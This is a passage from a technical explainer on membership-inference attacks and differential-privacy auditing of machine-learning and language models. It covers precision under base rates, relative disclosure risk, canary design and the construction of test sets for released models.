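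If an attacker can guess a missing detail in a record, such as a diagnosis, more accurately for members than for non-members, he can also test for membership. He hides the diagnosis in a complete record, guesses it, and labels the person a member if the guess is right. Yeom and colleagues used a reduction of this kind to prove that an advantage in inferring attributes implies a membership advantage. A model that gives attackers no membership advantage therefore gives them no such advantage in inferring attributes. They found no comparable result in the other direction.

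Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, consider the largest membership advantage that any attack could achieve against a differentially private procedure, at any threshold. They prove that a release can't raise an attacker's chance of singling someone out, inferring an attribute or reconstructing a record by more than this advantage, whatever the chance was beforehand. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, the limit is 52 percentage points. A standard conversion from the published epsilon of 10.6 gives a limit of more than 99 points, which allows almost any increase.

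Standard privacy software can compute the maximum advantage, because it equals the delta that a procedure satisfies when epsilon is zero. The maximum advantage is also harder for an organisation to manipulate, because it doesn't require an assumption about the attacker's starting chance. Kulynych's team warn that when a risk figure depends on that chance, an organisation can make the risk look small by assuming an unrealistically low one.

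Differences between probabilities are a poor way to describe rare events, however. A Gaussian trade-off curve with a maximum advantage of 52 points has a mu of about 1.41. Under that guarantee, an attacker who begins with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being right about a rare diagnosis could raise it to about 1%. This is a hundredfold increase, but a gain of only about one percentage point, far below 52.

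Adding just enough noise to meet a target advantage can also let attackers detect more members at low false-positive rates. Kulynych and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this for a target of 50 points, equivalent to a success rate of 75%. Two simple procedures show how it happens. One is randomised response with a 75% chance of a correct report, and the other reveals the truth half the time and otherwise publishes nothing. Both limit the advantage to 50 points, but at a false-positive rate of 10%, an attacker can detect 30% of members under randomised response and 60% under the second procedure. Kulynych and colleagues estimate that tuning noise to advantage alone could also raise the detection rate by about 30 points, though they note that the increase can be much smaller for Gaussian noise.

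Their remedy is to choose a false-positive rate and the lowest acceptable false-negative rate, then set the noise so that no attack at that false-positive rate can achieve a lower false-negative rate. This can also make the model more accurate. In a test that fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, accuracy was up to 18 percentage points higher than when the noise was derived from a single epsilon, at the same attack risk. They leave open which pair of rates a developer should aim for, including whether the 5% false-positive rate customary in science is compatible with data-protection law.

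### What a flag is worth

Neither the success rate nor the pair of error rates is enough for an insurer to judge how far to trust a result that flags someone as a member, because that also depends on what share of the people tested are members.

The attack from the worked example has a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Among 100,000 people of whom 100 are members, it flags 20 members and 999 of the 99,900 non-members. Only 20 of its 1,019 flags are right, so its precision is about 2%. In the original test, the same attack had the same two error rates, but half the people were members, so 200 of its 210 flags were right, a precision of 95%.

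The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Write π for the base rate, the share of members among the people tested. Out of N people, πN are members, and the attack correctly flags a share of them equal to its detection rate. The other (1 − π)N people are non-members, and it wrongly flags a share of them equal to its false-positive rate. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves

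precision = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

The same calculation is easier to do by hand with ratios:

correct flags : false flags = (members : non-members) × (detection rate / false-positive rate).

In the example, there is one member for every 999 non-members, and the attack is 20 times as likely to flag a given member as a given non-member. It therefore makes 20 correct flags for every 999 false ones.

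| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if half are members | Precision if 100 in 100,000 are members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 19% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Worked example | 20% | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| Indiscriminate | 59.5% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 0.15% |

All three attacks have a success rate of 59.5% on the even split. Recalculating the success rate for the larger population does not help, because an attack that flagged nobody would classify 99.9% of people correctly. The attack from the worked example would classify 98.9% correctly, mostly because it leaves nearly all the non-members unflagged.

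An attack with low precision can still cause harm. If an insurer raised the premiums of everyone flagged in the larger population, it would overcharge 999 people who never gave any data. The 20 real members would also pay more, even though the insurer could not tell them from the others.

Published attacks often look much weaker at a more realistic base rate. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, recalculated precision assuming that 10% of the people tested are members. For one of the image datasets in the original 2016 study of attacks on machine-learning models, precision fell from 97% to 78%. Even an attack with a very low false-positive rate can have poor precision if it detects few members. One such attack had a false-positive rate of 0.1% but detected only 1.5% of members, and its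 precision fell from 94% to 62.5%.

Jebreel and colleagues call an attack reliable if its precision is at least 95% at that base rate. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in their review met this standard, although some of the original papers reported too little to judge. Carlini and colleagues' attack mostly met it. On CIFAR-10, it detected 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, so with equal numbers of members and non-members, it would flag 2,200 members for every non-member. If only one person in 1,000 were a member, about 69% of the people it flagged would be members. To reach 95% precision at a base rate of one in 1,000, an attack would have to flag members at about 19,000 times the rate of non-members.

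A developer usually cannot know the right base rate, because it depends on whom the attacker tests. Someone who runs a national list of patients through a hospital's model may find that only one person in thousands is a member. An employer who knows that a job applicant attended that hospital in the relevant year may start with a 50% chance that the applicant is a member. *Investigating Statistical Privacy Frameworks from the Perspective of Hypothesis Testing* uses precision and the detection rate to choose epsilon, and finds that the appropriate value changes with the attacker's prior knowledge. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report error rates because neither depends on the share of members in the population. Readers can combine the two error rates with whatever base rate fits their case. If a developer reports only precision, readers must rely on a base rate that the developer could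 choose to make the risk look smaller.

### Relative disclosure risk

De Fondeville proposes relative disclosure risk, a measure that does not require a base rate. It is the largest factor by which a flag can multiply the attacker's belief that someone is a member. He takes the idea from epidemiology, where relative risk compares how often a disease occurs in people exposed to something and in people who were not.

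Dividing the precision by the base rate gives the factor for one attack:

detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate).

When members are very rare, π is close to zero and the factor is close to the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is 20 for the attack in the worked example, so a flag raises the probability of membership from 0.1% to nearly 2%. If the probability is already 50%, a flag raises it to 95%, a factor of only 1.9, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The relative disclosure risk is the highest ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate that any attack can achieve at any threshold.

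Pure differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, so it also caps the relative disclosure risk at e^ε. When ε is 1, an attack result can raise the probability that a person's data was in the training set to at most about 2.7 times its previous value.

Gaussian noise allows no such limit. Suppose a hospital publishes a noisy number, and one woman's record would shift it upwards by a known amount. The attacker compares how likely the published number is with and without the shift. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, this ratio stops growing once the number lies beyond the peaks of both curves. A Gaussian curve drops by a larger proportion with each step away from its peak, so the ratio keeps growing, and a high enough number makes her presence almost certain. Such numbers are very rare, but they make the relative disclosure risk infinite.

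The relative disclosure risk is also infinite for the procedure that sometimes publishes a patient's record, although that procedure is worse than Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise always leaves some doubt, and de Fondeville says it fails gracefully. To get a usable figure for Gaussian noise, he ignores false-positive rates below a chosen minimum, such as 1% or 0.1%. For a mu of 1, these minimums give the factors of 9 and 18 mentioned earlier. The choice of minimum is a judgement about how patient and selective an attacker might be, and the minimum has to be reported with the figure.

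De Fondeville considers relative risk more intuitive for non-specialists because it doesn't require explaining Type I and Type II errors, though he doesn't report testing this with readers. A data subject can also multiply her own starting chance by the relative risk to get an upper limit. But relative risk doesn't show how many members an attack finds. An attack that detects one member in a million without any false positives has the same infinite ratio as the selective attack, which detects 19%, so a release board would still want to see the detection rate.

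### The deniability objection

Some researchers doubt that a membership flag proves much about a person, however low the false-positive rate. The computer scientist Josep Domingo-Ferrer's *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), published in the International Workshop on Data Privacy Management's *DPM 2025 Pre-proceedings*, is a conceptual paper without new experiments. It concludes that most privacy attacks seem less effective in the real world than a first reading of the literature suggests. Help Net Security brought this view to a wider audience in a news article about the paper, under a stronger headline, *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown*.

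In his example, an attacker, Alice, wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training set. She finds that it contains a record with Neil's age, sex and postcode. Unless the training data cover the whole population, the record may belong to somebody else with the same details, and Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. If the data do cover everyone, Alice learns nothing from finding him there. She might still learn his income, but only if all the matching records show a similar one.

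Jebreel and colleagues call this the membership paradox. Domingo-Ferrer is one of the three authors, so their paper develops his argument and is not independent support for it. They add that an attack is a real threat only if it works reliably and with reasonable resources against a model that is accurate enough for practical use and not overfitted (that is, not much better on its training data than on new data). None of the attacks they reviewed met all these conditions. They conclude that the loss of accuracy from differential privacy is often unjustified.

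The paradox depends on Alice knowing little about Neil. Several people may share his age, sex and postcode, but if she holds his full blood test results or a copy of his clinical note, a second person with the same record is very unlikely. A flag can also be reliable when the training set covers only part of the population. The selective attack is right every time whether the training set covers half the population or a thousandth of it. Jebreel and colleagues assume in their calculations that 90% of the people tested are outside the training set, and 16 combinations of attack and dataset still reach a precision of 95%.

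They could reply that inferring membership reliably is not the same as learning a confidential fact, which is true for many datasets. But both papers acknowledge that membership is revealing when everyone in the training data shares a sensitive condition, even if no column records it. For example, Knolle and colleagues describe an immunotherapy model trained only on data from cancer patients. The objection is therefore stronger for broad collections of data than for the specialised medical datasets that cause most concern.

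*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) challenges even the medical case. In a typical experiment on a model trained on lung-cancer patients, the members and non-members all have lung cancer, so the attack only determines which patients the researchers happened to select and reveals nothing new about anyone's health. That is true if the attacker already knows the diagnosis. But an insurer who has a customer's blood test and doesn't know her health would learn from her membership that she has had cancer. The objection still exposes a weakness in the experiment, because the insurer would mostly be testing people without cancer, and a false-positive rate measured on cancer patients may not hold for them.

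The conditions about overfitting and cost also hold only in some cases. In 27 of the 37 cases where Jebreel and colleagues could check, the attacked model was more than ten percentage points more accurate on its training data than on new data. Much of the literature therefore probably exaggerates the danger, but they reviewed classifiers, not models that generate text. The attack by Chen and colleagues on fine-tuned language models avoids the cost of training comparison models by using the public base model instead. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its precision would be about 94% if half the people tested were members, 62% if a tenth were, and 1.4% if one in 1,000 were. Whether a flagged person could plausibly deny membership would therefore depend mainly on who the attacker had chosen to test.

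How certain an attacker must be depends on the attacker's goal. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, consider an author who wants to convince a third party that a developer trained a model on her work. She would have to show that the attack rarely flags texts outside the training data, which they argue is impossible for an ordinary text and a large released model. They recommend other evidence, such as random test texts planted in advance, watermarks, or passages extracted from the model. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that a model's owner can efficiently construct evidence that discredits a membership claim, so an attacker could not rely on the claim in court.

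Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain matches can provide leads for further investigation. An insurer does not have to convince a court, so a lead may be enough for it to raise a premium or reject an application. In Knolle's hypothetical case, the insurer never explains the higher premium, and the former patient cannot deny the match because she does not know that anyone has flagged her.

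## How an audit turns attack results into a lower bound on leakage

A privacy audit tests a membership-inference attack on a model whose training data the auditor controls, so the auditor knows the right answers. The auditor writes a set of test texts, called canaries, adds a random half of them to the training data and attacks the finished model. If the attack separates the two halves better than a given epsilon allows, the training procedure cannot satisfy that epsilon. The audit therefore gives a lower bound on the true epsilon.

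*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) reports that early audits often looked for bugs in software that was supposed to be differentially private. Auditors now also check how close a proven guarantee is to the leakage they can demonstrate, and measure leakage from models that have no guarantee.

### The steps

An audit of a hospital's language model might go like this.

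1. The auditor writes several thousand invented clinical notes, all by the same recipe.
2. She tosses a coin for each note. Heads puts it into the training data, and tails keeps it out.
3. The developer trains the model as usual.
4. The auditor gives every canary a score, such as its average log-probability under the model.
5. She uses some of the canaries to choose a threshold, and flags those of the remaining canaries that score above it.
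6. She counts the withheld canaries she has flagged (false positives) and the inserted ones she has missed (false negatives).
7. She puts confidence limits on both error rates and solves the privacy inequality for epsilon.

The coin toss matters because the two groups must differ only in membership. If the inserted notes were all from 2024 and the withheld ones from 2026, an attack could separate them by date without using any information about the training.

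An auditor needs separate canaries for choosing the threshold because the best result from many thresholds tried on the same data is partly luck. If each try has a 5% chance of an inflated result, twenty independent tries would produce at least one 64% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real figure is lower, but the stated confidence no longer holds. Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that in their own experiments they tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest epsilon. They call the practice common and recommend the remedy in step 5.

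### A worked calculation

Suppose 1,000 inserted and 1,000 withheld canaries remain after the auditor sets her threshold, and she flags 200 of the inserted ones and 10 of the withheld ones. These counts come from the earlier worked example, where a detection rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1% implied an epsilon of at least ln 20, or about 3.0, if delta is negligible.

That figure does not account for sampling error in the two rates. Ten false positives is a small count, and another thousand canaries might have produced six or fifteen. The auditor therefore replaces each rate with whichever plausible value, given the data, implies the least leakage. The Clopper–Pearson method computes these values without approximations.

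- For the detection rate, it finds the lowest true rate that would still produce 200 or more flags in 1,000 with a probability of 2.5%. This is 17.6%.
- For the false-positive rate, it finds the highest true rate that would still produce 10 or fewer flags with a probability of 2.5%. This is 1.83%.

Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Then

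ε ≥ ln((17.6% − δ) / 1.83%) ≈ ln 9.6 ≈ 2.3.

Allowing for chance has lowered the result from 3.0 to 2.3, and only the second figure is a proper audit result.

The number of canaries also limits how much leakage an audit can prove. If an attack flags all 1,000 inserted canaries and none of the 1,000 withheld ones, the measured ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate is infinite. But a true false-positive rate of 0.37% would still leave all 1,000 withheld canaries unflagged 2.5% of the time, and by the same reasoning the true detection rate could be as low as 99.63%. The ratio of these limits is about 270, which proves only that epsilon is at least 5.6. With this many canaries, the audit would give the same bound even for a model that recited its training data on request.

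| Canaries inserted and withheld | Epsilon proved by 20% detection at 1% false positives | Epsilon proved by a perfect attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of each | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 of each | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 of each | 2.8 | 7.9 |

If a developer promised an epsilon of 8 but the software gave no privacy at all, none of these three audits could detect the fault by this calculation. A published audit result means little unless the ceiling is reported with it.

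Auditors can get more out of the same counts by making an assumption. Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Membership*, put Clopper–Pearson limits on both error rates and then solve for mu instead of epsilon:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-negative rate).

With the limits from the example, 1.83% and 82.4%, this gives a mu of 2.09 − 0.93, or about 1.16. At a delta of 10⁻⁵, that corresponds to an epsilon of about 5.2, more than twice the 2.3 from the direct calculation. The result is higher because it assumes that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, so one measured point fixes the entire curve, including false-positive rates too low to measure with 1,000 withheld canaries. This assumption is usually good for DP-SGD with many steps, but for a procedure with a different curve, 5.2 would not be a proven minimum. Auditors with identical data could therefore correctly report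 either 2.3 or 5.2, provided they stated their assumptions.

### Auditing with a single training run

The confidence limits above treat the 2,000 answers as independent. That would hold if the auditor trained 2,000 models, each with a coin toss for a single canary. Pradhan and colleagues did something similar, training 2,500 models for each estimate. This was feasible because the models were small or because they retrained only the last layer, but retraining a large language model thousands of times for an audit is impractical. They also warn that too few runs lead to an underestimate, and in one setting the estimate was still climbing at 2,500 runs.

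Putting all the canaries into one training run avoids training many models, but the auditor's guesses are then not independent. The canaries share the same random noise, and each inserted canary slightly changes the model used to score the others. For example, a training procedure might leak everything in one run out of twenty and nothing in the rest. An auditor who tested the leaking run would get 2,000 right answers, but they would count as only one observation. According to Steinke and colleagues, earlier auditors who used a single run this way had no proof that it was valid.

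In their method, the auditor guesses "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. If training satisfies pure differential privacy, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), as with the randomised-response device described earlier. They proved that the number of right guesses is then no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads from a coin with that bias, tossed once per guess. The auditor rules out every epsilon at which getting as many guesses right as she did would be very unlikely.

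In the worked example, suppose the auditor decided beforehand to guess "in" for the 210 highest scores, and 200 of these guesses were right. A coin that lands heads 92% of the time would produce at least 200 heads in 210 flips only once in twenty attempts. A 92% success rate corresponds to an epsilon of about 2.4, so the true epsilon is at least 2.4 with 95% confidence, if delta is negligible. This is close to the earlier 2.3, and the method needs only one training run and no assumption of independence.

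A delta above zero weakens the method because the proof has to cover strange procedures that usually behave well but occasionally reveal extra information about many canaries at once. In one of the paper's examples, with 100,000 canaries, 1,500 guesses and 95% confidence, allowing for this multiplies delta by about 1,300. A delta of 10⁻⁵ could then account for over 1% of the guesses being right, which is a lot when only about 5% are wrong. The example uses Gaussian noise with a mu of 1, for which the true epsilon is 4.38, but the best lower bound the method could give was about 2.7.

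Real training shows a similar gap. Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD, using 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training examples. The auditor had unusual access to the training process and could see every intermediate version of the model and choose exactly how each canary pushed its weights. For guaranteed upper bounds on epsilon of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points at an epsilon of 8.

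An auditor can close part of the gap by testing a whole trade-off curve instead of one epsilon-delta pair. *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) checks whether the guesses are compatible with the curve that the procedure is supposed to have, which gives tighter estimates from a single run. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) also tests the full curve, but it lets the auditor collect samples until the evidence is sufficient instead of fixing the number in advance. This method can work within one-run audits too.

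Another part of the gap arises because canaries can affect one another's scores. If two canaries are similar and the model trains on only one, it may also get better at predicting the withheld one, which then looks like a member. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability without Interference*, designed canaries to avoid this. They pick training examples that strongly affect their own scores but hardly affect one another's, then adjust them so that the model's representations of them overlap as little as possible.

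They tested the method on image classifiers, with 1,000 canaries in the main experiments. Making the canaries more distinct cut the interference about tenfold and raised the detection rate from 11% to 31% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The nearest competing design reached 15% and took about 100 hours to prepare, compared with 1.2 hours for this method. When they audited differentially private training, however, the two designs gave comparable results. Over 15 runs, the detection rate averaged 31% but fell as low as 17%, so a developer who audits once will not know whether the detection rate from that run is unusually high.

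### Canaries for language models

Choosing better canaries has made an even larger difference for language models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) observed that developers who planted canaries usually reported little memorisation, while researchers who tried to extract training data from similar models often succeeded. They attribute this contradiction to the developers planting random strings, whereas the extraction researchers recovered whatever the model had memorised most easily.

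In their main experiment, each canary was an ordinary passage followed by one unexpected token, and the attack measured how well the model predicted that token. They fine-tuned ten models on a collection of conversations without differential privacy, and each model saw each inserted canary about once. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the detection rate at 1% false positives varied with the choice of token as follows.

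| How the auditor chose the final token | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| At random, as in earlier work | 4.2% |
| The least likely token according to the model | 7.2% |
| One of the rarest tokens in the training data | 15.0% |
| An unlikely pair of ordinary tokens | 19.2% |
| A new token that occurs nowhere else | 49.6% |

The new tokens work so well because a language model has separate weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a token appears only in a canary, its weights change noticeably when the canary is in the training data. Taken at face value, the first and last rows correspond to epsilons of 1.4 and 3.9, though the model, the training method and the attack were the same.

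On Llama-3.2-1B, new tokens gave a lower detection rate than random tokens (28.2% against 44.2%), though a higher learning rate nearly doubled the rate for new tokens. The fine-tuning trained the model to predict only the canary's final token. When the training covered the whole text, as pretraining does, detection on Qwen2.5-0.5B fell to 13.2% for new tokens and 0.8% for random ones.

In a separate experiment, Panda and colleagues audited models they had trained with DP-SGD at an epsilon of 4. They used the one-run method with 1,000 canaries, half of them inserted, and 100 guesses. The attacker saw only the finished model's token probabilities. Across four versions of the experiment with GPT-2, the average lower bound on epsilon at 95% confidence was 0.97 with new-token canaries and 0.09 with random ones. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the bound was 0.96. Panda and colleagues describe this as the first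 audit of a language model to establish a substantial lower bound with such limited access. The test could not have confirmed an epsilon of 4, because even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would have proved only 2.99 at 99% confidence.

A token that appears in no real text is unlike the personal data it stands in for. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) wanted canaries that were easy to detect but still looked something like what a person might write. They used Google's Gemma 3 to generate realistic internal emails from an energy company around the year 2000, and raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At a temperature of 0.8 the emails read normally. At 2 they begin sensibly and then become incoherent, and at 3 they are mostly gibberish. Because the canaries contain no private data, the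 auditor can read them and repeat them in the training set without exposing anyone.

The team fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron. For each type of canary, they included 3,000 in the fine-tuning data and withheld another 3,000. They repeated the included ones 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. The score was the canary's log-probability after fine-tuning minus its log-probability before, which corrects for texts that were already easy to predict. They then estimated mu from the error rates.

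High-temperature canaries gave the strongest membership results, ahead of real Enron emails, form-filled personal details and pairs of rare tokens. With ten repetitions, the attack perfectly separated members from non-members among canaries that the smaller 1-billion-parameter Gemma had written at a temperature of 2. The estimated mu was 7.17, the highest value the paper's formula can produce with 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members. These mu values are estimates rather than strict lower bounds, because the formula takes the highest mu over many thresholds on the same canaries.

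Completely random strings worked less well as canaries than high-temperature emails unless the team repeated them 30 times. LoRA, the fine-tuning method, adjusts only a small set of added weights, and with so little capacity the model had trouble learning random strings. The best canary therefore depends on how the developer trains the model, and the strangest one is not always the easiest to detect.

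### "At least" and "at most"

A differential-privacy guarantee is an upper bound on epsilon, derived from a mathematical proof about the training procedure, while an audit uses an experiment to find a lower bound. For the models that Panda and colleagues trained, the upper bound was 4 and the audits gave a lower bound of about 1, so the true epsilon probably lies between them. Steinke and colleagues would like an estimate of the true value, but they say it is unclear what such an estimate should guarantee or how to interpret it.

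Readers who mistake an audited lower bound for a proven upper bound can badly underestimate the possible leakage. Suppose a developer reports "an audited epsilon of 1" for a model whose proven epsilon is 4. A reader who takes the 1 as a guarantee will conclude that no attack with a 1% false-positive rate can detect more than 2.7% of members, when the proven bound allows up to about 55%. To be accurate, the developer would need to say that the auditor's attack demonstrated leakage corresponding to an epsilon of 1, that a better attack may demonstrate more, and that the proof rules out leakage beyond an epsilon of 4.

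If the attack fails, the lower bound is zero, which is uninformative because epsilon is never negative. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 in several ways, adjusting the noise to keep the guaranteed epsilon at 4. When the model saw each canary about 100 times, the audit gave a lower bound of 0.84. When it saw each canary about once, the bound was zero. The bound was also zero when the training and the score covered the whole text instead of the final token.

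In a starker case, Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma with so little noise that the formal guarantee was a mu of about 13,000. A more realistic assumption about how often each example takes part in training lowers this to 572, but even a mu of 3 offers almost no privacy. They treated an estimated mu above 1.35, which corresponds to detecting 75% of members at a false-positive rate of 25%, as a sign of worrying leakage. Only the new synthetic canaries reached that level. A developer who had used any of the older canary types would have seen a fairly reassuring number for a model with practically no protection. The paper calls low measured leakage a "necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private.

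If a regulator ranks models by audited epsilon, a developer can improve its position by auditing badly, with few canaries, random strings as canaries, or an attacker who sees very little. With a guarantee, developers have a reason to be careful, because a more careful analysis usually lets them publish a smaller epsilon. Audited figures are comparable only if the auditors used the same canaries, access and number of guesses, and even then they show only how the models fared against one attack.

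An audit that uses only token probabilities tests only what an API user with those probabilities could do. A release board considering open weights needs an audit in which the attacker has at least the weights. If the board also wants to cover future attacks, it needs a privacy guarantee.

An audit is most conclusive when its lower bound exceeds the guarantee. Apart from the small chance of an unlucky sample, something must then be wrong with the proof, the software or the comparison between the bound and the guarantee. Pradhan and colleagues found a problem with the comparison. Standard software calculates guarantees for adding or removing a record, but their attack tried to tell which of two versions of a record the training data contained. An attacker faces this task when he knows that a patient is in the data and wants to learn her diagnosis. In several experiments the audited epsilon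 exceeded the published add-or-remove guarantee but stayed within the larger guarantee for replacing a record. The software had no bug, but the published guarantee did not cover the risk of an attacker learning a patient's diagnosis in this way.

### Whether canaries stand for real people

An audit's result depends heavily on whether the auditor chooses canaries that resemble ordinary records or canaries that are as easy to detect as possible. When Dagréou and colleagues used randomly chosen photographs as canaries, the attack detected 5% of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. It detected 22% of photographs with deliberately wrong labels and 31% of specially designed canaries. The choice of canary can therefore make the same kind of classifier appear to expose none of its members or almost a third of them.

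The case for crafted canaries is that a privacy guarantee has to hold for the most exposed person in the data, and the developer does not know who that is. Panda and colleagues argue that testing only typical training data may systematically underestimate the leakage, which is then discovered when someone extracts text from a released product. The guarantee also covers the worst case, so only a worst-case test can show whether it is close to the actual leakage.

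However, no patient's record contains a token that a developer invented for an audit. Mitchell and colleagues make this objection to earlier canaries, and add that canaries closer to the private data may do more to reassure people that data "like theirs" is safe. In one of their tests, the choice of canary made a large difference. They trained a second model on 100,000 emails that the fine-tuned model had generated, then looked for traces of the canaries in the second model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they detected 12% of the real Enron emails they had used as canaries, 33% of the most detectable synthetic canaries, which were generated at a temperature of 2, and 2.4% of the random strings that developers have traditionally planted.

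All of these canaries appeared ten times in the training data. With three copies instead of ten, detection of the temperature-2 canaries fell from 33% to 2.4%. Whether ten copies are realistic depends on the kind of information. A person probably wrote a given email once, but her phone number may appear under every message she sent. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing 800 secrets, made up of email addresses and phone numbers, into non-overlapping groups that appear at six different frequencies, the highest being at least 50 times. This kind of audit can measure leakage separately for details that occur once and details that occur often, rather than combining them in a single figure.

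Even well-chosen canaries give an average, which can hide the few people at greatest risk. Suppose an attack always flags ten of 1,000 inserted canaries, and flags each of the other 990 and each withheld canary 1% of the time. The auditor can expect about 20 flags among the inserted canaries and 10 among the withheld ones. With the confidence limits from the worked example, she cannot prove any epsilon above zero from these counts. If she uses a stricter threshold that flags exactly the ten exposed canaries and no withheld ones, she can prove an epsilon of about 0.3, even though anyone whose record resembled those ten would be completely exposed.

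More canaries would help, but they would not show the risk to a particular person. A single training run gives only one result per canary, flagged or not, which is not enough to calculate a detection rate for that canary. To measure one patient's risk, an auditor would have to train many models with her record and many without it, as Pradhan and colleagues did for their chosen targets. An auditor could do this for patients in a small medical classifier's training data, but not for everyone whose writing was used to train a large language model.

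A release board can work with this limitation by asking for two results, one for canaries that resemble the real records and one for the most detectable canaries the auditor can design. If the first shows substantial leakage, the board knows that ordinary people are exposed. If only the second does, the risk may be limited to unusual records, and the board has to find out whether the training data contain any. A data subject cannot tell which group she belongs to, so neither result gives her an upper limit on her own risk. Only a privacy guarantee whose privacy unit covers everything she contributed gives her that limit.

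## Measuring false positives on a model that is already released

An auditor who plants canaries before training knows which ones were left out, because she chose them at random. Someone who examines a finished model usually has no such record. She can often guess some texts that were in the training data, such as popular Wikipedia articles, and use them to measure a detection rate. The false-positive rate is harder to measure because it requires texts that could just as easily have been in the training data but were not. Developers seldom publish their data, and the web pages that a crawler skipped may differ from those it collected.

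A developer could let auditors measure false positives by setting aside a random sample of the data before training and giving them access to it. Few have done so. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, write that the only widely used held-out sets come from the Pile, a public text collection used to train the Pythia models, and to a lesser extent from Dolma, which was used to train the first OLMo models.

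Even an outsider with the full training data may struggle to decide which texts count as non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may share long passages with texts inside it, while a lightly reworded member no longer matches the original but may still contain the sensitive information. If a hospital leaves out a patient's letter but trains on another doctor's letter that quotes most of it, the first letter is formally a non-member. Flagging it therefore counts as a false positive, even though the model was trained on most of its text.

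Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often mistake a member's close neighbours for members. The false-positive rate among texts that resemble a member can therefore be much higher than among non-members in general.

### Tests that the date alone can pass

The easiest way to find texts that are certainly non-members is to take ones written after the developer finished collecting data. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, does this with Wikipedia. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023.

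A rule that flags every article unless it mentions 2023 or a later year would sort most of these articles correctly without looking at a model, and its measured false-positive rate might be 1%. But the rule flags nearly every old article, including one from 2015 that the developer happened to leave out. Its false-positive rate on texts that could have been members is therefore close to 100%.

An actual attack uses the probabilities the model assigns to a text, but these also depend on when the text was written. A model assigns lower probabilities to an article about a recent hurricane than to one about an old hurricane, because it has trained on plenty of other text about the old one. Part of the attack's apparent success at detecting membership therefore comes from differences in the articles' age.

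Three papers documented this problem in 2024. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues), a critical survey, counted more than ten recent attacks on language models and found that their inventors had mostly tested them on members and non-members collected after training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues) instead took its non-members from the held-out part of the Pile, and the attacks barely beat random guessing. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues) traced the apparent success of earlier attacks to non-members that came from a different distribution than the members.

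Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) used "blind baselines", simple classifiers that examine the texts and never query the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers outperformed the best reported attacks on several published test sets. Before publishing a false-positive rate, a developer can check the test set with a blind baseline, which takes little compute.

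### Better-matched tests on larger models

Two studies from October 2026 show how far the testing has improved. Both use OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data as well as the weights.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) built a test set from nine kinds of training text, including web pages, code and maths problems. The researchers took non-members from the same sources as the members and rejected any candidate with at least 20% of its 13-token sequences in the training data. A search program then picked members with similar vocabulary, the same average length and, where known, similar dates. As a check, they ran a blind classifier that only counted words, and its average AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

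The filtering was so strict that no candidate passed from arXiv papers or from a collection of mathematical proofs and code, and the researchers had to drop both sources. The texts that do pass have unusually little in common with the training data, so a false-positive rate measured on them may understate the rate for the near-copies that worry Rezaei and Liu.

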